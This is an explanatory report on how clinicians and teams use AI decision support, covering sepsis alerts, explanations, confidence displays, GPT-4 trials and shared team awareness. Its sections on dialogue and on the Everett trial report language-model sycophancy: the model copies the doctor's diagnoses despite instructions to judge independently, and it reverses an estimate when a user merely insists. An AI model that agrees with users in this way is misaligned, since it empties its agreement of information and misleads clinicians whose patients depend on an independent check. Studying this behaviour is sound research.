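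Experienced staff may care more about an alert's track record than the reasons given for it. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. They valued explanations when a system was new or a case unfamiliar, but thought them less important once they had learned how useful the system was. When they were shown alerts with two explanations that disagreed about which readings mattered, they weren't much worried as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert in the exercise was accurate, so the interviews can't show whether a convincing explanation would have led anyone to accept a wrong alert.

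### How well people sort good advice from bad

Experiments can test how users judge a single answer by having them assess a case with and without it. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that many such studies record only whether people accept or reject the answer. Clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, and a wrong diagnosis may still prompt a test that helps the patient. The experiments are therefore better at measuring how advice changes a judgement than how it affects patients.

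Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) reported an encouraging early result in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. They showed 21 endoscopists 504 short videos of growths in the bowel and asked them to decide whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. In the first session, the software only drew a box around the growth. At least two weeks later, the doctors saw the same videos with the software's diagnosis, which could change from frame to frame and came without reasons.

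The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% when they had the software's advice. Correct advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.5, while wrong advice cut those odds by nearly half. They were therefore selective about the advice they followed, but wrong advice still misled them at times. The session with advice always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

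Reverberi and colleagues conclude that doctors and software together beat either alone. This depends on how the software is scored on videos where it gives no clear answer. Leaving those videos out makes it about 85% accurate, better than the assisted doctors. Counting them as errors lowers its accuracy to 79% if a program interprets the changing output, or 73% if the doctors do. Counting them as errors seems fairer, since the doctors' own "uncertain" answers also counted against them, but the assisted doctors then beat the 79% by only one percentage point. A later review, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, however, concludes that endoscopists using AI often do worse than the AI alone, because they accept bad advice and dismiss good advice.

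Wrong advice reduced the expert doctors' accuracy more than the novices'. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being cautious, because they were more willing to accept a mistaken "adenoma" than to risk missing one.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can make bad advice more convincing, though they might be expected to help people reject it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. One group saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

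| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | Answer and confidence only | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. People still did better overall with the explanation than with the bare answer, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, they would do worse with the explanation once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The results do not suggest that people were checking the reasoning, since even low-quality explanations persuaded them when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanations often cited real warning signs, such as an uneven border, that were only partly present or hard to see. Zewe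 reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people with these explanations were also more confident in their wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. The AI's advice raised the doctors' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, and the researchers described them as resilient. But without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Accuracy would also stay the same if a doctor replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. There is stronger evidence that expertise helps in the results of 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

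The doctors' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the written explanations and 25.8 points with the bare answer, though the difference could be due to chance. With the explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI. This matters because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a specialist.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Other studies of specialists found clearer benefits from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists reviewing cases with scans. Some had no AI, and others saw a language model's diagnosis in one of three formats. A step-by-step account of the reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone, and 9.7% compared with a list comparing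 several possible diagnoses. In melanoma diagnosis, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) later reported better diagnoses too, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*.

The difference probably arises because some users can check an explanation more easily than others. A radiologist who reads that a shadow has a certain shape can look at that part of the scan and may notice if the explanation is wrong. A member of the public who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look too, but may not know how irregular a harmless mole can be. For that person, checking the explanation is about as hard as making the diagnosis, and believing it is much easier. This would also explain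 why the radiologists did less well with several possible diagnoses, which gave them more to check. This account is inferred from studies with different people and tasks, and a direct test would have to vary only the difficulty of checking.

If checking matters most, a system could help people judge the situation for themselves instead of explaining its recommendation. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared these two approaches in a simulated Mars landing. Their 180 participants studied six charts of a probe's planned descent, decided whether to go ahead, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. One group first saw information about the weather, the probe's position and its angle of entry.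 A second group got a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, such as that the heating looked risky. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

People made the correct final decision about 70% of the time without help and about 80% of the time with either kind of help. But those who got only the explanation switched to the AI's answer slightly more often, while those who saw the context were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI failed. For a user who will work with the system again, knowing when it fails may be more useful than knowing the reason for one recommendation.

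The comparison was slightly uneven. People in the context groups also received the AI's assessment of whether conditions were safe, which was always correct even though its landing recommendations were often wrong. Srivastava and Feigh also took the results for two of the four groups, context alone and no help, from their earlier experiments instead of running all four together.

On the ward, context information might be the patient's pulse over the past two days, the date of the operation and the current drugs. If the screen showed these beside the score, the nurse could notice the beta-blocker without asking the software about it.

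### Confidence displays

A system can also show its confidence in each answer. The software in the endoscopy experiment had no confidence display, but the doctors inferred high confidence when it kept to one diagnosis and low confidence when it often gave none. When they rated its confidence as very high, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 67% when they rated it very low. Among the cases where they had first disagreed with the software, they switched to its answer 89% of the time when its confidence seemed very high and 28% when it seemed very low. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that an easily readable sign of reliability in each case may matter more than an explanation of how the algorithm works, but they warn that a sign unrelated to accuracy could mislead people.

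A displayed confidence percentage isn't always enough for users to judge whether an answer is right. The lay people who saw only the dermatology AI's answer and its confidence still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong. They had little knowledge of their own to weigh against its answer, whereas the endoscopists knew fairly well when their own diagnoses were unreliable.

Confidence figures can also mislead when prevalence changes. Half of the photographs in the dermatology experiment showed melanoma. Suppose the AI correctly classified five-sixths of the melanomas and five-sixths of the moles. Its verdict of "melanoma" would then be right 83% of the time in the experiment. If people used the same AI at home, and 1 in 100 of the spots they checked was a melanoma, that verdict would be right about 5% of the time. A confidence figure based on the experiment's photographs would therefore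 be far too high for home use.

### Prompts to think first

Designers can also require users to form their own view before they rely on the system's answer. Zewe reports that the dermatology researchers favour this approach, in which users name a possible diagnosis and the AI then points out others to consider. The researchers had found that people who saw the AI's answer first tended to defer to it more. However, the users who most need this prompt may benefit least from it, because their own judgements are weaker. Lay people who were correct only when the AI was correct had scored 65.8% without its help, compared with 72.5% for the rest.

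The Mars experiment shows that deciding first does not fully protect users from accepting a wrong recommendation. Every participant had to make an initial decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, yet even with context or explanations, they ended up agreeing with the AI in roughly 40% of the cases where it was wrong. Some of them had probably already made the same mistake on their own.

Srivastava and Feigh also tested a more demanding prompt, in which half the participants had to rate each of the six charts as good, bad or "maybe" before deciding. It is unclear whether this affected accuracy, because their statistical table shows a significant effect ($p = 0.014$) but they report none in the text. Rating the charts lengthened each task more than the context or the explanations did.

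In a lighter version for sepsis alerts, the nurse could answer a question about how the patient looks before seeing the score. If answering took one minute, the 95 false alarms per 1,000 patients would take up just over an hour and a half of nurses' time. A nurse on a busy night might also click through the question without looking at the patient.

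## What changes when a person and the system reason through a case together?

In a dialogue, a person can tell the system what they think and get a reply. A nurse who forms her own view and then sees a score can keep or change that view, but she can't discuss it with the software. Most recent systems that can hold a dialogue use a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to write a reply piece by piece. The model works from the whole conversation so far, including what the user has typed.

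The user's opinion becomes part of the system's input. A nurse's opinion doesn't change a sepsis score of 12%, but a chatbot may change its answer after she shares her opinion with it.

### One short exchange

Suppose the invented ward adds a language model to its alert software. A doctor opens the alert for the woman who had bowel surgery two days ago and types that her fast pulse and slight fever are probably due to the operation. The model replies that both are common at this stage.

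That is true, but it only answers whether surgery could explain the readings. The doctor needs to know whether it is safe to leave her until the morning round, and a patient can have both a recent operation and sepsis. Nothing in a fluent, correct reply shows that it has answered an easier question, but the doctor could find out by asking the software to restate the question.

The doctor then asks which facts the reply used. The software lists the pulse, the temperature, the white-cell count and the date of surgery, but not the beta-blocker. When the doctor types that in, the software rates sepsis as more likely than before and suggests a blood culture.

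This revision has a good reason behind it. Suppose that, after such operations, a pulse of 104 on a beta-blocker is twice as common in patients with sepsis as in those without. The new fact then doubles the odds, and the risk rises from 12% to about 21%:

$$\frac{0.12}{0.88}\times 2 \approx 0.27, \qquad p = \frac{0.27}{1+0.27} \approx 21\%$$

The doctor is still unconvinced and types, "I really think this is just the surgery." The next reply calls this a reasonable reading and rates sepsis as unlikely. But the doctor's message added no new information about the patient, so the estimate should still be 21%. The doctor's opinion may be worth something, since an experienced doctor can notice things at the bedside that are hard to put into words, but it was already included in the first message. The doctor should ask which new fact changed the answer, and ignore the change if none did.

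Finally, the doctor writes in the notes that the AI also considers sepsis unlikely. A colleague who reads this will count two opinions, although the second is largely a copy of the first. To get a separate opinion, the doctor would have to start a new conversation and enter the facts without interpreting them.

### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises the first, in which fifty doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The doctors with GPT-4 therefore had access to much better answers than they gave. Goh's team suggested three explanations but did not test them: the doctors might have written poor prompts,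 dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or anchored on their own early ideas. Anchoring means letting the first idea or number you encounter pull later judgements towards it.

The second trial had a more encouraging result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) studied management reasoning, the choice of tests and treatments when several options may be defensible. For example, a doctor who finds a two-centimetre lung nodule by chance might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or just repeat the scan if the patient does not have long to live.

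*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a 2024 preprint, reports a trial that randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources, such as medical reference websites, or those resources alone. Each doctor had an hour for up to five cases, which unfolded in stages, and couldn't go back to change earlier answers. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers against lists of creditable points drawn up by expert panels. The preprint explains that these scores have no pass mark, so 40% is neither good nor bad in itself.

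Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and those without it scored 35.7%. After allowing for differences between doctors and between cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fits the data) of 2.7 to 10.2. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, but on only 25 answers. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from nine points in favour of GPT-4 alone to seven points in favour of doctors using it, so it's unclear from this trial whether the doctors added anything.

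Some of the gain may reflect longer answers. The graders gave credit for good points and took nothing off for bad ones, which rewards anyone who lists more options. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for answer length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. That adjustment may go too far, because a doctor who has considered more possibilities will also write more. Goh and colleagues also rated how likely each answer was to cause harm and found little difference overall. The share of answers with a high likelihood of harm was 4.2% with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, but the share with a medium likelihood was lower with GPT-4.

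*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, points out that the two trials' results may have differed because of the task, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors interacted with the model. The main results reveal little about the effect of that interaction, because a doctor who asked GPT-4 for one drug dose and a doctor who argued with it for ten minutes both counted as assisted. It is also unclear whether using a model changes how long doctors take. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found no overall difference in time, but the uncertainty was more than four minutes in either direction.

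### Which opinion comes first

Everett, Bunning and several members of Goh's group suspected that the interaction was the problem, so they designed a more structured one. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), they describe a version of GPT-4 with written instructions to assess the case itself and then compare its assessment with the doctor's. It presented the comparison in a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it (the doctor, the AI or both), and the findings for and against it. The doctor could then discuss any of this with the software.

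Seventy doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked on up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and then kept or revised them.

| Condition | Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 43 doctors, before they saw the AI's opinion | 75% |
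| AI second | The same 43 doctors, after they saw it | 82% |
| AI first | 27 other doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | GPT-4, 30 answers | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median. The 75% comes from the AI-second doctors' own first answers, so their seven-point gain combines the AI's help with the benefit of a second look at the case. The design can't separate the two because no group took a second look without AI.

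The order made little difference to the total score. The AI-first doctors scored three points higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from about two points lower to eight points higher, and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first doctors had a clearer lead of 8.9 points. They took 631 seconds per case and the AI-second doctors took 688, a gap that could be due to chance. When the team left out six AI-second doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

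GPT-4 scored higher than unaided doctors on these cases, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. This may be why the results seem to favour putting the AI first, but the same pull would do harm on cases that GPT-4 gets wrong. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI-first doctors did anchor on its answers, and cite an earlier radiology study that found this effect. Their trial can't measure it, because those doctors didn't record their own view beforehand. Advice could certainly mislead the AI-second doctors, whose scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it but fell in 12.

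Some evidence also supports considering the clinician's and the AI's opinions together. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues, in a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

### How much agreement is worth

Everett and colleagues also found signs of anchoring by the AI. In the AI-second group, the software received the doctor's answers along with the case. The 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, quotes the instruction to complete an independent analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". To test whether this worked, the team took 29 cases from each group, matched by patient, and compared the AI's diagnoses with those the AI-second doctors had first written down. GPT-4's list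 included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. Its suggested next steps fully overlapped with the doctor's in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

The team only thought of this check after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample is small, but the gap in diagnoses (14 cases against 1) is hard to put down to chance. They link the gap to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. Developers often train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The trial can't show that sycophancy was the cause. A model might repeat a doctor's list simply because it writes its reply as a continuation of the preceding text.

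Whatever the cause, copying makes agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor and a system each judge correctly whether a patient has sepsis 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time:

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.8}{0.8\times 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.2} \approx 94\%$$

Now suppose the system repeats the doctor's answer half of the time and judges for itself the other half. It then agrees with the doctor in 90% of the cases where the doctor is right, and in 60% of those where the doctor is wrong:

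$$\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.6} \approx 86\%$$

If the system always repeats the doctor, their agreement is right 80% of the time, which is no better than the doctor alone.

The half-copying system disagrees with the doctor only when it has assessed the case independently, so its disagreement is as strong a warning as a fully independent system's. When either system disagrees, the doctor's chance of being right falls to 50%. A user who suspects a chatbot of copying should therefore give less weight to its agreement but still take its objections seriously.

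The doctors in the trial may have given the agreement too much weight. In both groups, about 96% said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. For the AI-second doctors, some of that confidence may have come from seeing the AI repeat their own ideas.

Agreement can also be correct, which makes copying harder to spot. One AI-first doctor noticed that GPT-4 had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When the doctor pointed this out, GPT-4 replied "You're absolutely correct" and explained that the patient had felt feverish but had no measured fever. The doctor was right, but a model that tends to agree might give the same reply to a doctor who had misread the chart. The doctor therefore has to check the recorded temperature rather than rely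 on the reply.

Written instructions did not keep GPT-4's opinion independent, and in 10% of the AI-second cases it also left out the comparison table it was supposed to show. Software that gives the model the doctor's answers only after it has finished its own would probably be more reliable. This would protect only the model's first opinion, since it could still defer to the doctor in the discussion afterwards.

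The trial involved less of that discussion than its title suggests. A third of the AI-second doctors and 11% of the AI-first doctors typed only what the procedure required. Every AI-second doctor who did so still changed some part of an answer after reading the AI's opinion.

### Looking up facts instead of reasoning

Doctors may discuss cases even less when no procedure prompts them. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians think aloud over two difficult cases from real records. In one, they had to choose an antibiotic for a woman with a lung transplant, sepsis, failing kidneys and a severe penicillin allergy. The clinicians used the language model to look up facts such as doses or contraindications in 86% of the encounters, and skimmed the reply for a drug name or a number in 70%. These percentages are rough because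 they come from at most 24 encounters.

One clinician decided on an antibiotic plan aloud, asked the model for a kidney-adjusted dose, and stopped reading at the dosing information, although the reply went on to discuss alternatives. The clinician described scanning replies for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". A model that tends to agree with users will often give that reassurance, whether or not the plan is sound.

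But looking up facts has advantages. Several participants deliberately kept their questions narrow because they wanted to do the reasoning themselves. A doctor who asks only for a dose doesn't reveal a diagnosis for the model to copy, and gets a single fact that is easy to check. However, the answer is unlikely to include something the doctor has missed, and the doctor may never read it if it appears several paragraphs in.

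Rahdari and colleagues changed the procedure for the last five of the 12 clinicians. For part of the first case, these clinicians had to write a note to a specialist, as they would when asking a colleague for advice, and use it as their prompt. They read the replies more critically and checked whether they reflected their main concern and the limits on treatment. One complained that a "hemodynamic assessment" (a check of blood pressure and circulation) wasn't really a step, and that the reply should have started with giving the patient oxygen.

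The note probably helped because the clinicians had to write down their question and the important facts before they saw an answer, so they had something to check the reply against. A note like this could have helped the doctor on the ward catch both the easier question and the missing beta-blocker. However, the five clinicians were different people from the first seven, and nobody scored their decisions. A small change in procedure may make people read more carefully, but the study doesn't show that they then make better decisions.

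### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Another approach is to give users no recommendation to copy. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* that critics say recommendations make people reason backwards, starting with a finished answer and then deciding whether to believe it. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which helps people come up with hypotheses and weigh them but leaves the decision to them. On the ward, the doctor would name the possible explanations, and the software would set out the evidence for and against each.

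| Doctor's hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Normal effects of surgery | A slight fever and fast pulse are common on day two | A beta-blocker should have kept her pulse lower |
| Sepsis | Pulse of 104 despite the beta-blocker; platelets falling for two days | She is talking normally; platelets often fall after surgery anyway |
| Internal bleeding | Fast pulse soon after an operation | Blood pressure and haemoglobin are steady |

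This format makes empty agreement harder, because the software has to fill in the last column even for the doctor's favourite explanation. The doctor can also quickly see whether the beta-blocker is there. But the right explanation may not be on the doctor's list, and the doctor still has to decide how much weight to give each item.

Earlier experiments that Reicherts and colleagues summarise give some support to the idea of reasoning through a case together. In a simple text-classification task, Ma and colleagues compared recommendations, balanced lists of points for and against each answer, and arguments against the user's choice, and found advantages and disadvantages to each. In an aviation study, Zhang and colleagues found that pilots were less likely to over-rely on the system when it supported them throughout the decision, for example by highlighting constraints at nearby airports,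 than when it gave recommendations. Pilots decided faster when they had both this support and recommendations.

Reicherts and colleagues compared two versions of AI support with 21 people, most of them experienced investors, who managed a simulated portfolio of funds. In one version, a language model recommended trades. In the other, participants wrote down their plan and reasons, and the model inserted comments about risks and gaps into their text. About half the participants started with each version.

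| | Recommendation | Comments on the user's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| AI's apparent influence | 45% of trades came from its recommendations | 23% of trades weren't in the original plan |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

Participants spent almost all the extra time writing out their plans. The comments fitted better with their own thinking, while the recommendations gave them more new ideas for less effort, and overall preferences were evenly split. Reicherts and colleagues describe the decisions made with comments as slightly better, but the evidence for this is weak. The number of countries held varied far more between people than between the two versions, the balance across industries improved slightly more with recommendations,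 and they ran no significance tests. The model also commented on one plan instead of weighing several hypotheses, so the study only partially tested Miller's idea.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how individual pieces of information affect doctors' thinking about sepsis. They watched six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while deciding on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for four real patients, with AI information for three. The software found the 100 most similar past patients and used them to produce cues, such as an unusual feature of the case, a risk score or the share of doctors who had chosen a given treatment.

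Unusual features prompted some of the most careful reasoning. For one patient, the software flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. Her latest scan, however, had found no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for other signs to resolve the contradiction and concluded that she could take more fluid. The researchers saw no effect from listing the features that made a patient typical. Several doctors wanted to review the case before seeing any cues, and found the software most useful for judging plans they already had in mind, which fits Miller's proposal.

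But cues can steer people even without a recommendation. For another patient, every version of the software mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid from the body), sometimes only as one option among several. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these versions, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Whether the mention was a useful reminder or anchored doctors on the wrong treatment depends on whether diuretics were right for this patient. The study by Sivaraman and colleagues can't settle this because it examined how doctors reasoned and didn't score their decisions.

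Doctors also have to interpret the cues. One doctor who planned to stop fluids and give diuretics reconsidered after seeing that "pretty much nobody did that" for similar patients. The earlier doctors may have had good reasons or been following habit. Outcome figures can also have more than one explanation. If patients who got no blood-pressure drugs survived more often, their doctors may have withheld the drugs because they could see the patients were already recovering.

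People may still turn a list of evidence into a recommendation. Rahdari and colleagues showed clinicians different displays of the AI's reasoning. The clinicians liked seeing all the factors on one screen, but they also wanted a clear leading option. One, given a ranked list of diagnoses, asked, "Okay, but which one would you actually do?" Another said that a 63% confidence didn't correspond to any decision a doctor makes.

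Evidence for and against several hypotheses is likely to be most useful in hard cases with more than one defensible plan. For steps that guidelines already settle, such as giving antibiotics early for suspected sepsis, the doctors in Sivaraman's study mainly wanted the software to confirm what they were doing.

### What conversation logs can show

These studies are small and mostly use written cases, whereas chatbot companies hold records of real use on a far larger scale. In *The collaboration code*, Lynch (2026) analysed figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had sorted millions of conversations into five patterns and published totals for 3,365 work tasks from many occupations. In 57% of conversations, Claude helped people do a task by refining a draft with them, explaining something or checking their work. In the other 43%, it did the task for them, either from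 a single instruction or by repeatedly fixing errors.

Lynch expected people to use AI less for tasks where they often had to correct or check it, but these tasks made up a larger share of all use. Part of this result may be an artefact. The shares of the five patterns should add up to 100% for each task but average only about 55% in total, apparently because Lynch entered zeros for tasks without observed use. Those zeros alone would make less checking appear to go with less use.

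The labels also don't separate reasoning from looking things up. A doctor's question about a dose might count as "learning", part of the 57%, although Rahdari and colleagues would class it as using the model as a reference book. A user who repeatedly corrects the model's errors counts towards the 43%, even if they are paying close attention.

Logs record what people type but, as Lynch points out, not how useful, risky or trustworthy they find the system. They also can't show what someone read, understood or checked elsewhere. In a log, the doctor's exchange about the surgical patient would look like good collaboration, with several turns, a correction and a revised answer. It would look much the same whether the doctor understood why the beta-blocker mattered or just kept pushing until the software changed its answer. A nurse who asked one question, read the answer carefully and went to examine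 the patient would leave a much shorter log, which might be classified as handing over the task.

To measure understanding, researchers would also have to question the users. Before the doctor makes the final decision, researchers could ask what the reply left out, or how it would have changed if the patient had not been taking a beta-blocker.

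## What must a team understand when several people work around one system?

A doctor who works alone with the system has to understand its output and the patient. Members of a team also have to understand one another. In the mix-up over the surgical patient, three people got the alert and each left it to the others.

Sending an alert to more people can therefore make a missed alert more likely. Suppose a nurse who knows that nobody else gets the alerts responds to 90% of them and misses 10%. If three people get every alert, and each responds only 40% of the time because the other two might, the chance that nobody responds is

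$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 22\%$$

Each of the three would have to respond about 54% of the time to do as well as the one nurse. This assumes they decide independently. The result would be worse if one emergency distracted all three at once.

A hospital can avoid the problem by naming one person to respond, or by letting everyone see who has taken charge. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends showing nurses and pharmacists a doctor's reason for overriding an alert. One failure it lists is a system that showed these reasons to nobody.

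### Awareness, mental models and memory

Researchers use three concepts to describe what a team has to know. The first, situation awareness, is a person's grasp of what is happening now. The National Academies committee uses Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen soon.

Shared mental models last longer. They are the members' compatible ideas of how the task and their colleagues work, such as how often the alerts are right or how a doctor usually responds to one. Transactive memory is a group's system for storing and finding knowledge spread among its members, and it depends on people knowing who knows what.

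| Concept | Question for the ward team |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness: perception | Has everyone who needs the 12% seen it? |
| Situation awareness: comprehension | Does 12% call for a look at the patient, a blood culture or antibiotics? |
| Situation awareness: projection | How might she be in four hours, and will the doctor have seen her by then? |
| Shared mental model | Who normally acts first on an alert, and what does it mean if the doctor doesn't reply? |
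| Transactive memory | Who knows that she takes a beta-blocker, and who has followed her platelet count? |

In the committee's account, team members need a shared understanding only of what their jobs have in common. The rapid-response nurse doesn't need the platelet counts if the doctor has them, but all three need the same understanding of who is going to the bedside.

The committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That figure counts only the studies that found a link, so it doesn't show how consistent the link is.

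### One sepsis score, read by two professions

In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital, which had settled who sees the system's output and who acts on it. Every hour, the system estimates how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within four hours. It shows each patient on a card coloured yellow, orange or red for rising risk, or black if the patient already meets the hospital's definition of sepsis. Rapid-response nurses monitor the cards from elsewhere in the hospital. They check the records of patients with red or black cards and phone the senior emergency doctor, who decides what to do. If the doctor thinks sepsis is likely, the nurse makes sure the treatment steps happen.

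Interviews with eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors, begun four months after the launch, showed that the two groups read the cards differently. One nurse complained that doctors dismissed warnings about patients whose vital signs were stable, when the point was to act before they became unstable. Both sides could agree that such a patient looked well, but they disagreed at the level of projection, because the doctor took the card as a description of the patient's current state and the nurse took it as a forecast.

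For their part, the doctors reasonably complained that the model gave too much weight to blood cultures, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. One expected a call from Sepsis Watch an hour after every culture. The nurse could see a red card as new information while the doctor saw it as a repeat of their own suspicion. To interpret such a score, a team has to know which inputs come from its own actions.

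The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did, but this may have little to do with their profession. Duke trained the nurses in person and sent them results from the programme, whereas the doctors heard about it in meetings and by email. Three of the eight nurses had also helped to develop the programme, compared with one of the seven doctors. Several doctors asked to be told about cases they had missed and the model had caught.

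The arrangement also gave the output to nurses who lacked the standing to contest a decision. They could see the patients' cards but weren't with the patients. One said she didn't argue with doctors who weren't worried, because "I'm looking at a computer screen". Another thought doctors who didn't know her would react badly if she pressed for antibiotics. When doctors asked why a patient was red, the nurses often couldn't tell them, because the model's output didn't include reasons. This was a gap in the team's transactive memory, because the doctors turned to the nurses for knowledge that neither group had.

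Information could also arrive late. Nurses sometimes waited for more test results before calling, although the model already predicted well in a patient's first hour. A doctor who was resuscitating someone might be out of reach for an hour or two, which could use up half of the four-hour warning. After the call, the doctor still had to find and tell the junior doctor and the bedside nurse. Even so, doctors said a call got their attention when they would have ignored a pop-up. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

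The emergency department described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* divided the work differently. Nurses got the alert and decided whether to tell a doctor, which they did about 55% of the time. Patients whose doctors were told were more likely to get antibiotics promptly, though the nurses had presumably passed on the more worrying cases.

Stanford's software predicts when a patient is likely to deteriorate, and its alert is meant to prompt a nurse and doctor to have what Stanford Medicine (2024) calls "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened". They might not have talked because doctors spend most of the day moving between units, while each nurse stays mainly in one, according to the study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled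 Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients there and linked the programme to a 10.4-percentage-point fall in the risk of an emergency call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Hakimzada, who summarised the study for other hospital doctors, notes that it found no fall in deaths and did not test the model apart from the joint nurse-doctor procedure. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from getting nurses and doctors to talk, regardless of the model's score.

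Software can also carry knowledge from one profession to another. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol, reports that nurses often notice subtle changes before a patient's vital signs worsen, and then check on that patient more often. Doctors may not have time to read the nurses' notes. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the CONCERN software turns the timing and frequency of these checks into an hourly risk score that the whole team can see. This helps a doctor who wouldn't otherwise know that a nurse was worried. But because the score comes from the nurse's own checks, it isn't a second opinion.

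How people use an alert depends on their seniority as well as their profession. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* found that alerts in English hospitals gave junior staff more confidence to investigate and to call a senior colleague. Senior staff used the same alerts as reminders not to overlook a patient far down the list.

### Speaking up in simulated intensive care

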